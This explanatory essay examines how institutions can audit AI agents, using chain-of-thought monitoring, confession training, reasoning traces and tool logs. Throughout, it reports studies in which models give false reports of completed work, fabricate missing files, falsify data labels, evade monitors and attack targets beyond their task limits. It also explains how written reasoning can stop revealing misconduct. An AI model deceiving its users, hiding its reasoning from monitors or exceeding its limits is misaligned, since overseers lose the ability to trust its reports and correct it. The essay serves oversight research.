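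Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, give two reasons why reading a model's reasoning can expose misconduct. The first is that models must write out their reasoning for some tasks. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which produce text one small piece, or token, at a time. For each token, information passes through a fixed series of layers in one direction. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back. So the model must write down intermediate results when a task needs more consecutive steps than fit into one pass.

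The other reason is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't have to. In tests, models that cheated or sabotaged a task often wrote openly in their reasoning that they were doing so. But this tendency could change. Preferring patient 12 as a favour takes very little reasoning, so an agent could do it without writing anything down. Even for a difficult task, the text might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning.

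Korbak and colleagues also expect that changes in how developers build and train models could make the text less informative:

- Training that rewards only correct answers gives a model no reason to keep its reasoning readable.
- Training that rewards reasoning for looking good may make it less faithful.
- Training that rewards good-looking answers may have a similar effect, because the same parts of a model often produce both the answer and the reasoning.
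- New designs may let models reason at length without producing any text.

They warn that harmless-looking reasoning is not strong evidence of safety when a model could have done the task without writing anything. The strength of this evidence depends on how much of the agents' misconduct their reasoning reveals. Suppose agents run the compatibility check in 90 per cent of cases, and their reasoning never wrongly suggests that they skipped it.

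| Share of skipped checks that the reasoning reveals | Probability that the agent ran the check if the reasoning shows no problem |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.978 |
| 40% | 0.938 |
| 0% | 0.900 |

If an agent's reasoning does reveal a skipped check, that would settle the question in the first two cases. An institution can therefore learn much more from an admission than from reasoning that mentions no skipped check.

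### A model whose reasoning reveals less

In September 2026 OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of Astra's reasoning compared with earlier models. It had tested three kinds of monitor, automated systems that look for misconduct. One has access to the task and the model's reasoning, another to the task and the model's actions, and the third to everything. OpenAI measured each monitor's recall, the share of misconduct it detects.

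Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. The monitor with access to everything also did worse on Astra, with "significantly lower" results than for Sol at most output lengths, according to the system card as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI uses this kind of monitor for Astra in practice.

Astra can also do many more tasks without any written reasoning. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, suggesting that the length of task a model can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the argument that models have to write out their reasoning for difficult tasks, because fewer tasks are now difficult enough to require it. Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning, and it sometimes evaded monitors when OpenAI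 instructed it to.

OpenAI is still investigating why Astra's control over its reasoning increased. It is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it, and quite confident that changes in the model's design did not cause the increase. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly, which allows more reasoning between tokens. Several safety experts told Fortune they were alarmed, mainly because other companies might copy the technique and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

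OpenAI nevertheless considers Astra better aligned than Sol, meaning it acts more as its developers intend. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, a monitor flagged serious misconduct 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But OpenAI identified misconduct by judging the models' reasoning. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, the monitor will flag Astra less often even if its behaviour is no better. The two models would have misbehaved equally often if the monitor's recall, the share of misconduct it catches, was 47 per cent as high for Astra as for Sol.

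This objection applies less to results based on what the models did. In simulated workplaces, Astra caused an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised transaction, in 3.4 per cent of cases, compared with 18.8 per cent for Sol. So Astra probably did improve, but the number of flags is a poor measure of how much it improved.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) sets out two conditions for basing a robust argument for a model's safety on its written reasoning. The model would have to keep producing reasoning that monitors can use, and developers would have to establish that it can't cause a catastrophe without that reasoning. Astra makes both conditions harder to meet. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

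### False reports of completed work

An agent's account of its work can be false even if nobody has attacked the agent or asked it to lie. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 language models 200 tasks that the models couldn't properly complete. In some, the tool for reading a file was broken. In others, the file didn't contain the answer, or the agent had to download a file that didn't exist. The agents could have reported the problem, but they often guessed or made something up and presented the result as if everything had worked.

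When the file-reading tool was broken, the share of final reports that didn't mention the fault ranged from 27.5 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 97.5 per cent for Kimi-k2. In another type of task, the agent couldn't open the right file but could open one with a similar name. GLM-4.5 used the wrong file without saying so in 90 per cent of cases. Some agents that couldn't download a document wrote one themselves, saved it under the expected name, and based their answer on it.

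Guo and colleagues define deception by comparing the agent's final report with a complete record of what it did. A function Φ is 1 if the task appears to have succeeded and 0 if it appears to have failed, and the agent has deceived the user if

`Φ(report, goal) > Φ(record, goal)`

This definition avoids the difficulty with FIPA's sincerity condition, because nobody has to determine what the agent believed. But it also counts an agent that overlooked an error message as a deceiver, so "false report" would be a more accurate term. An institution can apply the definition only if it has the record, and Guo and colleagues assume that users see only the report.

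Telling the agents not to do this helped only a little. False reports were much more common when the agents had to answer in a strict format, such as multiple choice. An institution whose form allows only "compatible" or "incompatible" may therefore be encouraging agents to guess, and should add an option for "I could not run the check".

These were models from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra is considerably more honest about its work than Sol, even though its reasoning is harder to monitor. In coding tasks chosen to provoke misleading reports, such as claims to have verified something, Sol made such reports four times as often as Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to say so ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI was testing its own models, and it left out the standard instructions that discourage this behaviour.

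Asking an agent again may not reveal a false report, because the second answer does not come from an independent source. In a test by Apollo Research, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims or failed to correct them.

### Training models to admit faults

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to make a model's account of its own work more reliable. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking gives its answer, it is asked for a confession, which must list the instructions it should have followed, assess whether it followed each one, and mention any doubts. Another model grades the confession for honesty and completeness, and this grade never affects the reward for the original answer.

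A model that cheats can therefore keep its reward for cheating and earn another by admitting it. Boaz Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2026), compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers used this procedure 25 per cent of the time and otherwise trained the model on ordinary tasks.

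In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence without making sure the numbers were right. It admitted in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases on average. Read literally, this is a share of all cases, so the share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about 9 per cent if the model broke instructions in half of all cases, and 44 per cent if it did so in a tenth.

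OpenAI also trained a model with a weak grader that the model could fool. Its answers got worse, as judged by a stronger grader, but its confessions became more accurate. OpenAI suggests that an honest account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a false one that convinces the grader. Confessions also worked when the model had answered without written reasoning, which could make them useful for models like Astra.

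Nearly all the missed violations involved ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed. An agent that had unknowingly checked the wrong patient would probably not confess. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and has not yet tried it at large scale.

An institution would find it hard to use confessions from external agents because it can't tell whether an agent has had this training. Fining agents for what they confess would also give their owners a reason to choose or train agents that confess less. To avoid this, the institution would have to treat an admitted violation more leniently than one it discovered itself, as with hospitals that report their own mistakes.

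### Reasoning traces or public observables

*Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes using agents' reasoning as the main audit evidence. Before each important action, the agent must identify the action, review the applicable rules, and reason about whether they permit it. It then proceeds, changes its plan, or passes the decision to a human. It writes a trace of its reasoning for an append-only log. Bandara and colleagues argue that agents who reason about rules can apply them to situations the designers didn't foresee, as employees do when they understand the purpose of a policy.

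The test used a supply-chain system for supermarkets, with four scenarios run ten times each. The agents made the right decision in 38 of the 40 runs, and the traces were complete and correctly structured in all 40, including the two where the decision was wrong. In those two runs, the agent retrieved the right rules and recognised the conflict but still reached the wrong conclusion.

One of these errors concerned a 45,000-dollar order, which needed human approval because it was above 10,000 dollars. An ordinary program could have enforced that limit by comparing two numbers. Bandara and colleagues recommend adding fixed checks where an application needs certainty. They didn't test whether the traces were faithful, and 40 runs of one system are too few to learn much about rare failures.

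The agent's instructions also require it to write the trace for an audit log. Korbak and colleagues point out that when a model not trained for extended reasoning writes out its thoughts on request, training has shaped that text to look helpful and harmless, like any other output. A trace written for auditors may be shaped in the same way, which would make it closer to a report on the agent's reasoning than to a view of the process itself.

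UK AISI found a more serious example of an agent considering a rule and then breaking it when it tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises. In a set of runs likely to lead to violations, Astra's reasoning addressed the limits of its task every time, but it still often attacked targets outside those limits. Astra frequently considered that the environment might be a simulation, so it might have behaved differently in a real one. Even so, an auditor who checked only whether the agent had thought about the rule would have passed all these runs.

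Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues take the opposite position in a companion paper to their market experiment. They argue that an institution must not depend on what happens inside an agent, because signals from inside are "cheap to fake and impossible to verify". As in the experiment, software compares agents' actions and messages with published rules and sanctions violators, who can regain full standing by complying. The same rules can apply to any kind of agent, and outsiders can audit them without access to anyone's model.

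The argument for sanctions is that an agent will comply if the sanction is larger than anything it could gain from a violation. This assumes that the institution detects every violation. Sanctions don't deter violations that the institution can never detect, so governing by what is observable works only for violations that leave observable evidence.

They also argue that their approach takes less work for large groups. To show that 100 agents are safe by examining the agents themselves, someone would have to check each agent and all 4,950 pairs, since two agents might behave badly only in combination. With their approach, the institution's rules need checking only once, and the institution then monitors the 100 agents. But to detect collusion, it has to compare agents with each other, as the monitor in the market experiment did with the firms' quantities, so monitoring still involves some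 of the work of checking pairs.

### One report of a compatibility check

The allocator's report that it ran the compatibility check is a good test of both positions. Suppose the check is a request to a laboratory's service, which returns a signed result naming the heart and the patient. The request passes through the institution's platform, so the institution has a tool log, a record of each request and its reply. In every case below, the agent reports that it ran the check and that the heart is compatible.

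| What really happened | Written reasoning | Tool log | Signed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never made the request | May reveal this | No request | None |
| The service failed, and the agent guessed | May reveal this | An error message | None |
| The agent checked the wrong patient | Probably looks normal | The wrong patient's number | Names the wrong patient |
| The result was "incompatible" | May reveal why the agent ignored it | The true result | "Incompatible", if the agent hands it over |
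| The laboratory mixed up two samples | Looks normal | Looks normal | Valid but wrong |

In each of the first four cases, the tool log shows that the report was false, whatever the agent wrote. The agent's reasoning can't establish that the check took place, because an agent that can invent a file's contents can also write "the tissue test found no conflict". Bandara and colleagues' system logs the agents' tool calls alongside their traces, and for this norm the tool calls would be the better evidence.

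An agent's stated reasoning can still help explain a violation that the log has established. An agent that overlooked an error message needs a different repair from one that noticed it and decided to guess. But the institution should be cautious about using stated reasoning to set the size of a fine, since it may not reflect how the agent actually decided.

A tool log helps an institution verify an agent's report only if the institution or someone it trusts keeps the log. If the agent's owner keeps it, the log is another report that the institution can't verify. If the check takes place outside the platform, the best substitute is to require a signed result before the assignment, because the agent can't forge a favourable result, though it could withhold an unfavourable one.

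Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore have the better case on the compatibility norm, but they offer little on the favouritism norm, because a fair choice and an unfair one can leave the same record. OpenAI found a similar limit when its monitors had access only to actions. They could flag highly destructive behaviour, but it would be hard to tell from actions alone whether a model had deliberately done poorly on a test or lacked the ability. Reasoning that reveals favouritism may be the only evidence of it in an individual case.

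An institution that can read such reasoning could use it to decide which assignments to investigate, without treating the absence of incriminating statements as proof of fairness. If the institution fined owners based on this reasoning, they would have a reason to train their agents to write nothing incriminating. Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend that developers show users their models' reasoning, partly because this could create pressure to make the reasoning look safe. Basing sanctions only on what an investigation finds would reduce that pressure but not remove it, because owners would still prefer agents that attract fewer investigations.
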